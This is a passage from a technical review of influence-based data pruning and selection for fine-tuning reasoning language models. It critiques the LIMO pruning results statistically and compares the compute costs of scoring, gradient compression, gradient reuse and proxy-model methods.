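With α = ½, the method stops counting influence on a question once the total reaches the threshold κ, which favors keeping examples that help with other questions. It needs no retraining between choices because pruning already produces the scores it uses, one for each pair of training example and target answer. However, it still adds effects together below the threshold, and it was tested on six datasets in a general data-valuation benchmark, not on language-model fine-tuning.

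### Rescoring after each partial cut

A more direct remedy is to remove a few examples, retrain the model, score the remaining examples again, and repeat. Hu and colleagues compared this with scoring once and removing the top-ranked examples together. They tested both on linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network, and rescoring found groups with more influence in every setting. In a simulation with two clusters of 50 points that pulled the model in opposite directions, the two approaches did about equally well for groups of up to 50. Rescoring did better for larger groups, because removing the first cluster changed the effects of the remaining points.

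Hu and colleagues proved that rescoring finds the best pair in their cancellation case only if the most influential single example belongs to that pair. With amplification, the best group may be a cluster whose members each look less important than an example outside it. Rescoring then removes the wrong example first and never puts it back.

Its success also depends on the score. The table shows the estimated change in the target's loss when each method removes one zero and then the other from the four training points.

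| Method | First zero | Second zero | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed influence | −0.500 | −0.500 | −1.000 |
| Interaction term, without refitting | −0.375 | −0.125 | −0.500 |
| Refitting, then influence | −0.500 | −0.296 | −0.796 |
| Refitting, then influence with the interaction term | −0.375 | +0.099 | −0.276 |
| Actual change | −0.444 | +0.444 | 0 |

After the first removal, θ is 2.67 and the target's loss is only 0.056, yet the ordinary influence score still predicts that removing the second zero would lower the loss by 0.296. Predicting correctly that this removal would raise the loss requires both refitting and the interaction term. Even then, the procedure must be able to stop early, because a fixed quota of two would remove the second zero anyway.

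The main drawback is the time spent retraining. On a simulated regression with 75,000 points and 50 predictors, Huang and colleagues found that the fastest additive method took 0.03 seconds, while greedy removal with refitting took 75.5 seconds, more than 2,500 times as long. That is still practical, but linear regression has shortcuts for updating the fit that a language model lacks.

Hu and colleagues' neural network had only about 100,000 parameters and 5,000 training images. For each of 50 test images, they looked for a separate group of 50 training images to remove, averaging over five models at every step. Removing one image at a time would have required roughly 10,000 training runs. They removed five per step and continued training from the previous weights, which took 8 epochs instead of 30, but the evaluation still took about 28 hours.

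Pruning LIMO would need only one sequence of removals, because all the target answers contribute to a single ranking. Removing 80 solutions at once takes two fine-tuning runs, one to compute the scores and one to train the final model. Removing them 10 at a time would take nine runs and eight rounds of scoring. Averaging the scores over five seeds in each round would raise the total to 41 runs.

Continuing from the previous weights would save much of this computation, but it is a poor fit for LIMO. After ten passes through the data, the model has already learned from the solutions that the next step removes, and further training without them may not undo that. The final model, in contrast, is trained from the original weights without those solutions.

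The target answers should stay fixed across rounds, because rebuilding *C* and *I* each time would change the scores for reasons unrelated to the removed solutions, such as answers that flip by chance. Random variation between runs could also reorder the ranking. If changing the seed alters the list of 80 solutions to remove as much as removing the first 10 does, the later rounds mostly reflect noise.

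## Math accuracy after influence-based pruning

Humane and colleagues removed their selected solutions from LIMO all at once and retrained from the original model. One of their three mild cuts beat random removal by a clear margin on GSM8K in a single training run. On the harder math benchmarks, its lead over random removal was at most a handful of answers.

### Training and evaluation

Each run fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for ten epochs on eight H100 GPUs. The learning rate peaked at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and then decayed on a cosine schedule. The team saved a checkpoint every two epochs and tested the one with the highest MATH500 score. The model received each problem without worked examples and generated eight answers of up to 16,384 tokens at a sampling temperature of 0.6. The team trained only one model per setting, so each row in the result tables comes from a single run.

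Choosing the version by its MATH500 score complicates the comparison because the best version came at different points in training for different datasets. The paper does not list the epochs, so one row may describe a model after four epochs and the next a model after ten. This difference could affect which dataset looks best. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) tested models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Solutions to which a model already assigned high probability gave faster early gains, while low-probability solutions became more useful to the larger models as training continued.

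MATH500 also supplied the target answers, so Humane and colleagues treat it as a validation set and leave it out of their result tables.

### Removing a tenth of LIMO

The table gives pass@1 in percent. All the pruned sets keep 90% of LIMO except the Correct cut, which keeps 80%.

| Training data | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | AMC23 | AIME24 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined cut | 81.1 | 8.8 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 16.5 |
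| Incorrect cut | 78.8 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 0.4 | 14.4 |
| Correct cut (80%) | 79.2 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 15.0 |
| RDS+ | 80.2 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 0.4 | 15.5 |
| Mid-PPL | 80.5 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| Random | 78.4 | 8.7 | 10.9 | 0.4 | 15.1 |
| Full LIMO | 77.2 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| No fine-tuning | 59.6 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 29.7 |

Humane and colleagues conclude that their influence-selected subsets match or outperform the three baselines. This fairly describes the Combined cut, except on AIME24, where all the scores amount to zero, one or two correct answers out of 240. But the Incorrect cut tied with random removal on AMC23 and did worse on OlympiadBench and GPQA. The Correct cut did worse than random removal on AMC23 (7.2% against 10.9%) and OlympiadBench (6.9% against 8.7%).

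Losing more data probably doesn't explain the Correct cut's low scores, although it removed twice as many solutions as the random cut and there is no random 20% cut to compare it with. When Humane and colleagues removed a random half of LIMO, the model still scored 8.4% on OlympiadBench and 8.8% on AMC23.

The abstract claims only that influence-based pruning consistently beats perplexity and embedding baselines. It does not mention random removal, which was a stronger baseline than Mid-PPL on four of the five benchmarks.

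### The size of the lead in answers

Converting the percentages to counts shows how large each difference is. The last column gives an upper limit on the standard error from sampling eight answers per question. It is an upper limit because the calculation assumes all questions are equally hard, which overstates the error.

| Benchmark | Answers graded | Correct, Combined cut | Correct, random | Lead | Standard error of the lead, at most |
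|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10,552 | 8,561 | 8,272 | 289 | 58 |
| OlympiadBench | 5,400 | 475 | 467 | 8 | 29 |
| AMC23 | 320 | 37 | 35 | 2 | 8 |
| AIME24 | 240 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| GPQA | 1,584 | 262 | 239 | 23 | 21 |

Only the Combined cut's lead on GSM8K is too large to come from sampling. On AMC23, the difference between 11.6% and 10.9% is two answers. By the same calculation, the Correct cut's shortfall on OlympiadBench is a real difference between these two models, at 94 answers with a standard error of at most 28. If the GSM8K result counts as evidence for the Combined cut, the OlympiadBench result should also count as evidence against the Correct cut.

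Scores on the small contests are noisy even with eight answers per question. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) drew 128 answers to each 2024 AIME problem from one model and split them into 16 sets of eight. The standard deviation between sets was about 2 to 6 percentage points. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model three times on the same contest, changing only the sampling seed, and got eight-answer averages of 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9%. The model's average over four contests varied less, from 34.0% to 35.3%.

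*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 seeds for nine models on such tests. If each run used one answer per question, averaging the scores of eight answers per question would reduce the standard deviations to about 2 to 5 points.

These estimates assume that the eight answers to a question can differ, but the printed top-k setting of 1 should make them identical. The simplest explanation is a misprint. However, the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) notes that outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero, so the setting could be correct. If it is, and small numerical differences caused the variation, the eight answers would be nearly identical and averaging them would remove little noise.

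### Variation between training runs

Sampling error describes how much a score would change if the *same* model were tested again. Retraining on the same data with a different seed could change the score by much more. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned to reason in Greek in three runs that differed only in their seed. The runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on average. This 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe in the study. In the weakest run, 41% of responses lacked the answer line that the grader looked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two.

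A closer comparison is *PPL-Factory* (Zhang and Gross, 2026), which fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10% of the GSM8K training set. The paper gives two scores for each selection method and describes all of them as averages over several runs. However, every score in one set corresponds to a whole number of correct answers on the test set, which suggests single runs. The other set is consistent with averages of five runs. The two scores differ by 1.0 point for random selection, 1.3 for a rule that selects middle-perplexity examples, and 3.0 for the paper's proposed method. If this reading is right, a single run on GSM8K can easily differ from the average by a point or more, and sometimes by three.

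Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, roughly what these gaps suggest. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, slightly more than the Combined cut's 2.7-point lead over random removal. Humane and colleagues also compared three influence cuts with only one random cut. If all four were equally good, the best of the three would still beat the random one by 1.7 points on average. Five runs per setting would reduce the standard error of the difference to 1.3 points, small enough for a 2.7-point lead to be evidence of a real difference.

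The results of the three influence cuts hint at how large this variation was. The models trained after the Combined and Incorrect cuts scored 81.1% and 78.8% on GSM8K, a gap almost as large as the lead over random removal. If both cuts removed the same 80 solutions, as their description implies, the gap is due only to chance. If the team used looser thresholds for the Combined cut, the gap could also reflect a difference in the data.

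### Why random removal beat the full dataset

The Combined cut beat training on all of LIMO by 3.9 points on GSM8K, 2.0 on OlympiadBench and 3.4 on AMC23. Random removal gained 1.2, 1.8 and 2.8 points on the same benchmarks. Most of the improvement on the two harder benchmarks, OlympiadBench and AMC23, therefore did not depend on which solutions were removed.

One possible reason is that the pruned runs were shorter. Ten epochs on 720 solutions take 10% fewer updates than ten epochs on 800, and less training may help a model that has started to memorize its examples. The run on the full dataset may also have been unlucky. Both explanations fit the result of the random 50% cut, which also beat the full dataset on all four benchmarks reported for it.

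Humane and colleagues do not report a run on all 800 solutions with the same number of updates as the pruned runs, so their results don't separate the effect of the data from that of shorter training. They also report no repeats of the full run with other seeds, which would show whether 77.2% was typical.

Random subsets sometimes beat full datasets in other work too. In single runs by Zhang and Gross, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored higher on MATH after training on a random 10% of the data than after training on all of it (28.8% against 27.2%). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored slightly lower with the random 10% (35.2% against 36.2%).

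### Removing half of LIMO

For the heavier cut, Humane and colleagues ranked the solutions with the sign-and-square rule and kept the top 400. They do not report AIME24 scores for this test.

| Training data | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | AMC23 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-and-square rule | 79.8 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 16.5 |
| RDS+ | 79.6 | 7.7 | 8.1 | 17.7 |
| Mid-PPL | 78.0 | 6.8 | 9.4 | 16.8 |
| Random | 78.0 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 21.3 |
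| Full LIMO | 77.2 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 12.0 |

With the heavier cut, the influence rule's lead over random removal on GSM8K shrank from 2.7 points to 1.8, even though removing more data gives a ranking more room to beat chance. RDS+ came within 0.2 points of the influence rule, a difference of about 20 answers out of 10,552. On AMC23, the influence rule got 31 answers right, compared with 30 for Mid-PPL and 28 for random removal. On OlympiadBench, random removal was ahead by six answers out of 5,400.

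The paper also states that the influence rule did best on MATH500, but it gives no MATH500 scores. Even with scores, this result would be weak evidence because MATH500 was the validation set.

The clearest difference in the table is on GPQA, where the influence rule did worse than random removal after a 50% cut, scoring 16.5% against 21.3%. Humane and colleagues write that GPQA performance improved with heavier pruning because less training on mathematics does less damage to other abilities. Scores did improve for the baselines when the cut increased from 10% to 50%, rising from 15.1% to 21.3% for random removal, from 12.4% to 16.8% for Mid-PPL and from 15.5% to 17.7% for RDS+. With the influence rule, the score stayed at 16.5%. A possible explanation is that the rule keeps solutions with large effects on the model, which may also change its other behavior more, but nobody has tested this.

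Every fine-tuned Llama model scored below 25% on GPQA, the score expected from guessing among four options. A model that had only forgotten some science would still guess right about a quarter of the time, so many responses probably contained no readable choice. The models may have imitated LIMO's long solutions and never reached an answer.

If some fine-tuned models finish more of their answers than others, part of a gain on GSM8K could come from finishing more answers rather than from better reasoning. The paper does not give the share of responses that end with an answer, which would show whether this happened.

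### The same subsets on a Qwen model

Humane and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model already specialized in mathematics, on the subsets they had chosen with Llama.

| Training data | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | AMC23 | AIME24 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined cut | 95.7 | 46.4 | 57.8 | 19.2 | 32.2 |
| Incorrect cut | 95.8 | 46.4 | 57.2 | 16.7 | 32.3 |
| Correct cut (80%) | 95.7 | 46.4 | 60.0 | 14.6 | 32.5 |
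| RDS+ | 95.7 | 46.7 | 60.9 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| Mid-PPL | 95.7 | 46.2 | 61.3 | 15.8 | 31.7 |
| Random | 95.8 | 46.0 | 57.8 | 20.4 | 33.0 |
| Full LIMO | 95.8 | 46.9 | 54.7 | 15.4 | 33.4 |
| No fine-tuning | 95.4 | 38.8 | 58.1 | 11.3 | 29.3 |

No rule was consistently best. The full dataset scored highest on OlympiadBench and GPQA, random removal on AIME24, and Mid-PPL on AMC23. An influence cut scored highest only on GSM8K, where the Incorrect cut beat the full dataset by about one question out of 1,319.

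Humane and colleagues call the transfer inconclusive, which fits the results better than calling it a failure. GSM8K left little room for a difference because the model scored 95.4% before any fine-tuning. On OlympiadBench, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 38.8% to between 46.0% and 46.9%, regardless of which solutions were removed. Either scores computed on Llama are wrong for Qwen, or removing a tenth of LIMO makes little difference to Qwen whichever tenth is removed. Pruning LIMO with scores computed on Qwen would help distinguish these explanations, but the experiment did not include this.

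### The limits that Humane and colleagues state

The paper acknowledges several of these weaknesses. It notes that each setting was trained only once and recommends several seeds with confidence intervals. It also notes that it used few baselines, tested only one model size and did not count the computation spent on scoring.

Another stated limitation is that the LIMO team had already filtered out questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct could solve, so few obviously bad examples may remain in the dataset. The choice of Llama is also a problem, because *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* notes that the smallest fine-tuning sets work best on larger models. The Llama model has 8 billion parameters and solves almost no AIME problems, so researchers cannot tell from testing it whether pruning improves the kind of reasoning LIMO was built to teach.

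Humane and colleagues also treat the quality of an example as fixed, although they expect it to change as models improve. They planned a larger study covering more datasets, model sizes and selection methods. The listed change in their December 2025 revision is a link to the code. The code could settle the questions about the sign of the scores, the thresholds and the sampling setting, but not the one about seeds.

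### Changing the mix of math and code

Kou and colleagues used influence scores to decide what kinds of examples a dataset should contain. Their method, Infra, averages example scores by subject and difficulty, which should cancel some of the error in individual scores. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Bespoke-Stratos-17k, a set of about 17,000 math and code solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and computed the scores with EK-FAC on the MLP layers.

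Hard math problems had the highest average influence on math, and easy code problems had the highest influence on code. The team therefore replaced easy math problems with hard ones and hard code problems with easy ones, keeping the dataset the same size. The replacements came from a larger collection with the same question sources and teacher model. As a control, the team also made the opposite replacements.

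| Model and training mix | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 10.0% | 6.7% | 77.2% | 33.8% |
| 7B, harder math and easier code | 20.0% | 16.7% | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| 7B, easier math and harder code | 13.0% | 10.0% | 76.4% | 30.0% |
| 14B, original | 20.0% | 13.3% | 84.4% | 45.3% |
| 14B, harder math and easier code | 23.0% | 23.3% | 84.4% | 45.5% |
| 14B, easier math and harder code | 20.0% | 23.3% | 83.0% | 43.8% |

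Kou and colleagues describe the opposite mix as the worst, which is true on MATH500 and LiveCodeBench. But on the AIME exams it did at least as well as the original mix, and with the 14-billion-parameter model it matched the recommended mix on AIME25. Based on the influence scores, this change should have hurt math, but it raised three of the four AIME results. Either these exams are too small to test that prediction, or adding new problems helps regardless of their difficulty.

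The results on the larger tests fit the predictions better, but the effects are small. On MATH500, the 7B model answered five more questions correctly with the recommended mix, and the 14B model showed no gain. The strongest result is on LiveCodeBench, where the 7B model solved about 15 fewer of the 400 problems after training on harder code and easier math.

In a second experiment, Kou and colleagues edited the solutions. Many solutions include a search for another approach after a correct answer, which some researchers regard as wasted effort. When Kou and colleagues deleted these passages and recomputed the scores, the scores fell, so they predicted that the passages were useful. They then tested this by having GPT-4o cut the passages from the whole dataset and retraining. Accuracy dropped from 77.2% to 73.8% on MATH500 and from 33.8% to 32.0% on LiveCodeBench. Most attribution studies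 do not test their predictions by retraining. However, cutting the passages also shortened the solutions, and the experiment had no control that removed equally long passages of another kind.

Kou and colleagues also checked whether the ranking stayed stable with fewer target questions, this time with Llama-3-8B trained on short solutions. For math, rankings from 10, 25 and 50 questions had correlations of 0.52, 0.60 and 0.70 with the ranking from 100. They consider this robust, and it may be enough for averages over whole categories. It is less reassuring for pruning, because two rankings with a correlation of 0.7 agree on only about half of the worst 10% if the scores follow a bell curve. With an unstable ranking, pruning could select one set of 80 LIMO solutions using 50 target answers and a substantially different set using 100.

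### Pruning preference and chat data

The reward-model experiment in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* used about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, each labeled with a person's choice of the better one. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA to predict the choices, scored every pair against 100 validation pairs, and retrained without the worst-scoring pairs.

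Removing 10% of the data gave the largest improvement, 1.5 points over training on all of it. On a test set of 1,000 pairs, that is about 15 pairs, roughly the standard error of one accuracy score, and the paper reports that the gain is not statistically significant. The advantage over removing the same amount at random was clearer. Preference data should be a favorable case for this method, because 20 to 40% of it is noisy, according to an estimate the paper cites. If removing the worst tenth adds only 1.5 points there, a large gain from removing a tenth of LIMO would be surprising.

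*In2Core* (2024), an earlier project, made a stronger claim for removing half a dataset. It scored 50,000 chat examples with DataInf and kept the 25,000 that most reduced the loss on 250 held-out conversations. The paper's text reports that training on this half gave lower perplexity than training on the full dataset, but a figure caption describes the half as better than every alternative except the full dataset.

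The researchers also measured perplexity on the same 250 conversations they had used to compute the scores, which favors the model trained on the selected half. On MMLU, which they had not used to compute the scores, that model got 30% and the model trained on all the data got 32%. Random guessing among MMLU's four options gives 25%, so neither result is much evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

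### Later tests on larger datasets

No published study appears to have repeated the LIMO experiment with several seeds or applied the same cuts to a larger, less filtered set of math solutions. Zhang and Gross cite its result as an improvement over simple rules but do not test influence functions themselves. Later research has mostly been on selection, as with DeGMatch, or on reinforcement learning, where Zhu and colleagues use influence to choose training questions.

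Zhang and Gross's five-run averages show that careful selection can matter on a less curated dataset. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 71.4% after training on all of GSM8K's training questions and 65.7% after training on a random 10%. It scored 70.2% with the 10% chosen by PPL-Factory, which selects partly at random from examples of medium difficulty, as measured by the model's loss on the reasoning and the final answer. It scored 72.5% with the 10% chosen by Data Whisperer, an attention-based selection method. Both methods beat random selection by more than the 2.7 points by which the best influence-based cut beat random removal on LIMO. But they kept a tenth of the data instead of removing a tenth, and neither uses influence functions.

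*MathaMAGICal* (2026), the most recent retraining test, used two small models, one pretrained on web text and the other on code, and gave both the same 800 steps of math training. The attribution scores predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly, with linear datamodeling scores of 0.995 and 0.996. Compared with the data overall, worked examples were more than twice as common among the 5% of examples ranked most helpful and at least twice as common among the 5% ranked most harmful.

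The researchers then deleted whole categories of examples and trained each model for 600 more steps from a checkpoint the paper calls "pre-transition". When trained without worked examples, both models got 0 of 200 test problems right. When the same amount of data was removed at random, they averaged 129.5 and 160.5 correct. Deleting verbal explanations of procedures did no more harm than random removal.

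Worked examples were the only category the model could not learn without, yet they made up most of the bottom of this ranking. Someone who looked through the bottom could wrongly conclude that the model didn't need worked examples and remove them all. A pruning rule would be much less drastic because it would remove only the worst-scoring ones.

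## The cost of scoring and the reuse of scores across models

Humane and colleagues' ranking of LIMO requires a model that has already trained on the whole dataset, so the compute needed for scoring is large compared with what a 10% cut saves. Their comparison leaves out this scoring compute.

### The bill for pruning LIMO

A convenient unit of compute is one epoch of training on the full dataset. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, count a backward pass as twice the compute of a forward pass. Training on an example or computing its gradient for a score therefore takes as much compute as three forward passes. The table shows the resulting estimates for LIMO, assuming 100 target answers, all answers as long as LIMO's solutions, and a Hessian fit that uses the whole dataset.

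| Step | Cost in epochs |
|---|---|
| First fine-tuning run | 10 |
| Answers to 500 questions, before and after fine-tuning | 0.4 |
| Hessian fit, two passes over the data | 2 |
| Gradients for 100 target answers | 0.1 |
| Gradients for 800 training examples | 1 |
| Second fine-tuning run, on 720 examples | 9 |
| Total | 22.5 |

Measured in epochs on the full dataset, training once on all of LIMO takes 10 units of compute. Let *E* be the number of epochs, ρ the fraction of examples removed, and *s* the compute for the scoring steps that follow the first run, here 3.5. Scoring takes *E* + *s* in total, and one pruned run saves ρ*E*. Since ρ is less than 1, a single pruned run always saves less compute than the first run uses, so it could not make up for scoring even if the gradients and the Hessian took no compute.

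Computing gradients on the starting model avoids the first fine-tuning run, but it also rules out *C* and *I*, which depend on the fine-tuned model's answers. The gradients would still take as much compute as one epoch of training, which is what a 10% cut in the data saves over ten epochs. In a five-epoch run, the cut would save only half an epoch.

Reuse changes the sum. The number of pruned runs needed to break even is

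$$R\ge\frac{E+s}{\rho E},$$

which is 14 runs for a 10% cut and 3 for a 50% cut. If the first run would have taken place anyway, for instance as a baseline, only *s* remains to be repaid, and the numbers fall to 4 and 1. One ten-epoch run on a model 14 times the size of the scoring model would also repay a 10% cut, provided that the ranking suits the larger model.

For 800 examples, though, the amount of compute is manageable, and the reason to use it would be better accuracy. The method should then be compared with other uses of 22.5 epochs. For example, one could train two models on all of LIMO with different seeds and keep the one with the higher MATH500 score, which would take slightly less compute. Humane and colleagues did not test this alternative.

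### Measured costs for 93,733 long solutions

Selection is more likely to save at least as much compute as scoring uses, because it discards most of the pool. Lee and colleagues measured the compute needed to score their pool of DeepSeek-R1 solutions on Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 processors. The table also includes GIST, a method that compares gradients within the space spanned by the target gradients.

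| Selection rule | Scoring cost in GPU-hours | Average math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Longest solutions | Almost none | 58.7% |
| RDS+ | 12 | 58.2% |
| GIST | 57 | 58.0% |
| DeGMatch | 59 | 60.7% |
| TAROT | 200 | 57.1% |
| LESS | 200 | 57.0% |

RDS+ needs only a forward pass and DeGMatch needs one gradient per solution, while LESS and TAROT need a warm-up run and gradients at four checkpoints. None of these requirements includes an EK-FAC fit. The amount of compute depends more on text length than on the number of examples. For example, 26,061 long code solutions took 35 GPU-hours, while 53,195 shorter science solutions took 16.

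Fine-tuning on 10,000 solutions for five epochs typically took another 60 to 70 GPU-hours. Lee and colleagues do not give the time for the full pool. At the speed of their random run, which took 53 GPU-hours, three epochs on all 93,733 solutions would take about 300 GPU-hours. DeGMatch plus one training run takes about 125, less than half that time. LESS plus one run takes about 260, so it saves little time, and it gave a less accurate model.

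Once the training gradients exist, adding a target takes at most 0.11 GPU-hours for the target gradients and about five minutes on a CPU. However, each target also gets its own fine-tuned model. With DeGMatch, five targets would take about 380 GPU-hours, more than the single full-data run, which produces one model for all five.

### Accuracy at equal total compute

Lee and colleagues gave every method the same number of examples. In an older study of short instruction data, Yin and Rush gave every method the same total compute, including the compute used for scoring. They fine-tuned more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters for one epoch on 2.5% to 100% of a pool of about 96 million tokens. Their target tasks were MMLU, BBH and IFEval, none of which is a dedicated math test.

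Scoring the pool with LESS on a 7-billion-parameter model took 8.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, nearly twice as many as a full epoch of training. LESS gave the best results at equal subset sizes, but at equal total compute it did worse than BM25, which matches words, and a small embedding model. This held for training models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

When a 7-billion-parameter model chose the data for a 70-billion-parameter one, however, perplexity and LESS outperformed the rules that need little compute. From curves fitted to the smaller models, Yin and Rush estimate that the trained model should be about 5 times the size of the scoring model for perplexity to be worth the compute, and about 10 times for gradient-based scoring. Spreading the scoring compute over several targets also helped. With the 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU, LESS matched the best trade-off between compute and accuracy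 at 10 targets and passed it at 20.

These ratios probably overstate how much compute scoring takes relative to training on reasoning data, because training for five or ten epochs takes more compute while scoring takes the same amount. The fitted curves also assume that every method reaches the same accuracy once it has used the whole pool. This excludes the case that motivates pruning, in which some examples are harmful and training on a subset works better than training on the full dataset.

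### Compressing gradients

At two bytes per number, one gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes, and 93,733 of them would take 1.3 petabytes. DeGMatch compresses each gradient to 16,384 numbers, so all 93,733 take about 6 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Sindlinger and colleagues note that one can store a compressed gradient and reuse it for every target. Compression also makes comparisons faster, but each gradient still has to be computed.

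Random projection roughly preserves dot products, which is enough for methods that compare gradients directly. But an influence function also inverts a curvature matrix, and projection changes that matrix. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how many dimensions the projection then needs. Without damping, it needs at least as many as there are independent directions with nonzero curvature. For a large model whose curvature is computed from one gradient per example, that is about one dimension per example, or about 94,000 for Lee and colleagues' pool.

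Damping lowers the requirement. What counts is the effective dimension,

$$d_\lambda=\sum_j\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\lambda},$$

where λⱼ is the curvature in direction *j*. Five directions with curvatures of 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 have an effective dimension of 4.4 when λ is 0.01 but only 2.5 when λ is 1. The price of heavier damping is a weaker correction from the Hessian.

The theoretical bound on the error is proportional to the sizes of the two gradients, measured through the inverse curvature, rather than to the score itself, so a score near zero can change sign. Projection can also add error because the gradients of target answers can have components in directions where the training data have no curvature. These components contribute nothing to a training example's true influence, but projection mixes them with the other components and creates spurious influence. The bound on this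 second error shrinks with the square root of the number of projection dimensions, so halving the bound requires four times as many dimensions.

### Reusing old gradients

Gradients go out of date as a model trains. Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, measured how quickly this affects LESS scores. In their main setup, they mixed 5,000 GSM8K problems with 5,000 general instructions from the Dolly dataset. They stored the training gradients after 80 steps of a warm-up run and combined them with new target gradients 40 steps later. Across seven combinations of model, pool, target and seed, the old and new rankings correlated at 0.95 to 0.99, but the old gradients missed 10 to 22% of the examples in the new top tenth. The same error rate in a 10% cut of LIMO would replace 8 to 18 of the 80 solutions.

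Their remedy is to recompute only the gradients near the cutoff:

1. Rank all the examples using the old training gradients and the new target gradients.
2. Recompute the gradients of the top 30%.
3. Fit a straight line from old scores to new ones on those examples, and use it to adjust the scores of the rest.
4. Select from the updated ranking.

This recovered the exact top tenth in all seven cases, while recomputing a random 30% recovered only 89 to 92% of it. For the main model, each round of scoring after the first took 1,201 seconds instead of 4,049. The first round still needs every gradient, so total scoring time falls by a factor of 1.5 over two rounds and 2.3 over five. Pruning would instead need new gradients for the bottom of the ranking.

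An accurate shortcut also reproduces the flaws in the original scores. When Su and colleagues selected the top 1,000 examples by score, all were GSM8K problems, and most were short. The table gives Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on GSM8K after training, averaged over three selection seeds.

| Selection of 1,000 examples | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest scores, all gradients recomputed | 26.3% |
| Random | 38.9% |
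| Quotas for source and length, 30% recomputed | 51.0% |
| Quotas for source and length, all recomputed | 55.3% |

Choosing only GSM8K problems gave lower GSM8K scores than a random mix. All these scores are low for this model, partly because the test required exact matches within 256 tokens, so some of the differences may reflect answer format. The 4.3-point loss from reusing gradients is about one standard deviation across training runs, but it is probably not just noise, since reusing gradients also gave worse results in every pair when Su and colleagues retrained on fixed selections.

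This method would naturally suit repeated rounds of pruning, but each round starts a new training run, and the experiments reused gradients only within a single run.

### Scoring with a smaller model

A smaller model makes each gradient cheaper. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, built such models by compressing the model they wanted to train. Their method, IProX, replaces each large weight matrix *W* with a product Ŵ of two thin matrices. Ordinary compression keeps Ŵ close to *W*, but in a toy network it distorted the influence ranking long before it did much damage to the loss. IProX instead minimizes

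$$\big\|C_\delta^{1/2}\,(W-\widehat W)\,C_h^{1/2}\big\|_F^2,$$

where *C*_h and *C*_δ are averages of products of the layer's inputs and of its output gradients, the same quantities that K-FAC uses. This penalizes errors most where inputs are large and the loss is sensitive. A short training stage then brings the small model's gradients and output probabilities closer to the original's.

Chen and colleagues selected 5% of Dolly with K-FAC influence functions and trained Llama-3.2-3B on it.

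| Scoring model | BBH | TyDiQA | Average with MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B itself | 48.4% | 41.9% | 48.9% |
| IProX, 2.5 billion parameters | 48.2% | 44.4% | 49.6% |
| IProX, 1.3 billion parameters | 47.3% | 39.1% | 47.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 46.2% | 38.1% | 46.8% |

Scoring took about 90 minutes with the full model, 40 with the ready-made 1-billion-parameter model, and 43 to 51 with IProX, including the time to build it. Compression is limited because the input and output layers are hard to shrink and quality drops sharply when the thin matrices become too small. None of the three tasks is mathematics, and the main comparisons lack a random baseline, so they show how the scoring models compare with one another but not how much any of them improves on random selection.

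For LIMO, such a proxy would save little. The gradients and the Hessian fit account for about 3 of the 13.5 epochs that scoring takes, and halving them would not shorten the first fine-tuning run.

### Whether a good example is good for every model

Scoring with one model and training another assumes that both benefit from the same examples. Yin and Rush's results support this within the Llama 2 family, where scores from a 7-billion-parameter model helped a model ten times larger. The evidence across families is weak, since transferring LIMO subsets from Llama to Qwen gave inconclusive results.

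Lee and colleagues recomputed DeGMatch's gradients for each model, and the selected solutions differed in length. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they were longer than random ones. With smaller selections, they were 34% longer than random ones for Phi-3.5-mini but 19% and 17% shorter for two Qwen models with 3 and 1.7 billion parameters. The same rule can favor long solutions for one model and short ones for another. Lee and colleagues did not train one model on another's selection, so it is unknown how much a mismatch would hurt performance.

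*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* reports a clearer reversal, but for selection by likelihood rather than influence. Two larger models answered the questions in MATH12K, a set of competition problems. For each of five Qwen models, the researchers then built two training sets, one with the answer to each question that the model assigned the highest probability and one with the answer it assigned the lowest. They trained the model on each set and tested it on ten benchmarks. The table counts the benchmarks on which each set gave better results, excluding ties.

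| Model size (parameters) | After one epoch: probable / improbable | After five epochs: probable / improbable |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10 / 0 | 9 / 0 |
| 3 billion | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| 4 billion | 10 / 0 | 6 / 3 |
| 7 billion | 8 / 0 | 3 / 6 |
| 8 billion | 9 / 1 | 1 / 9 |

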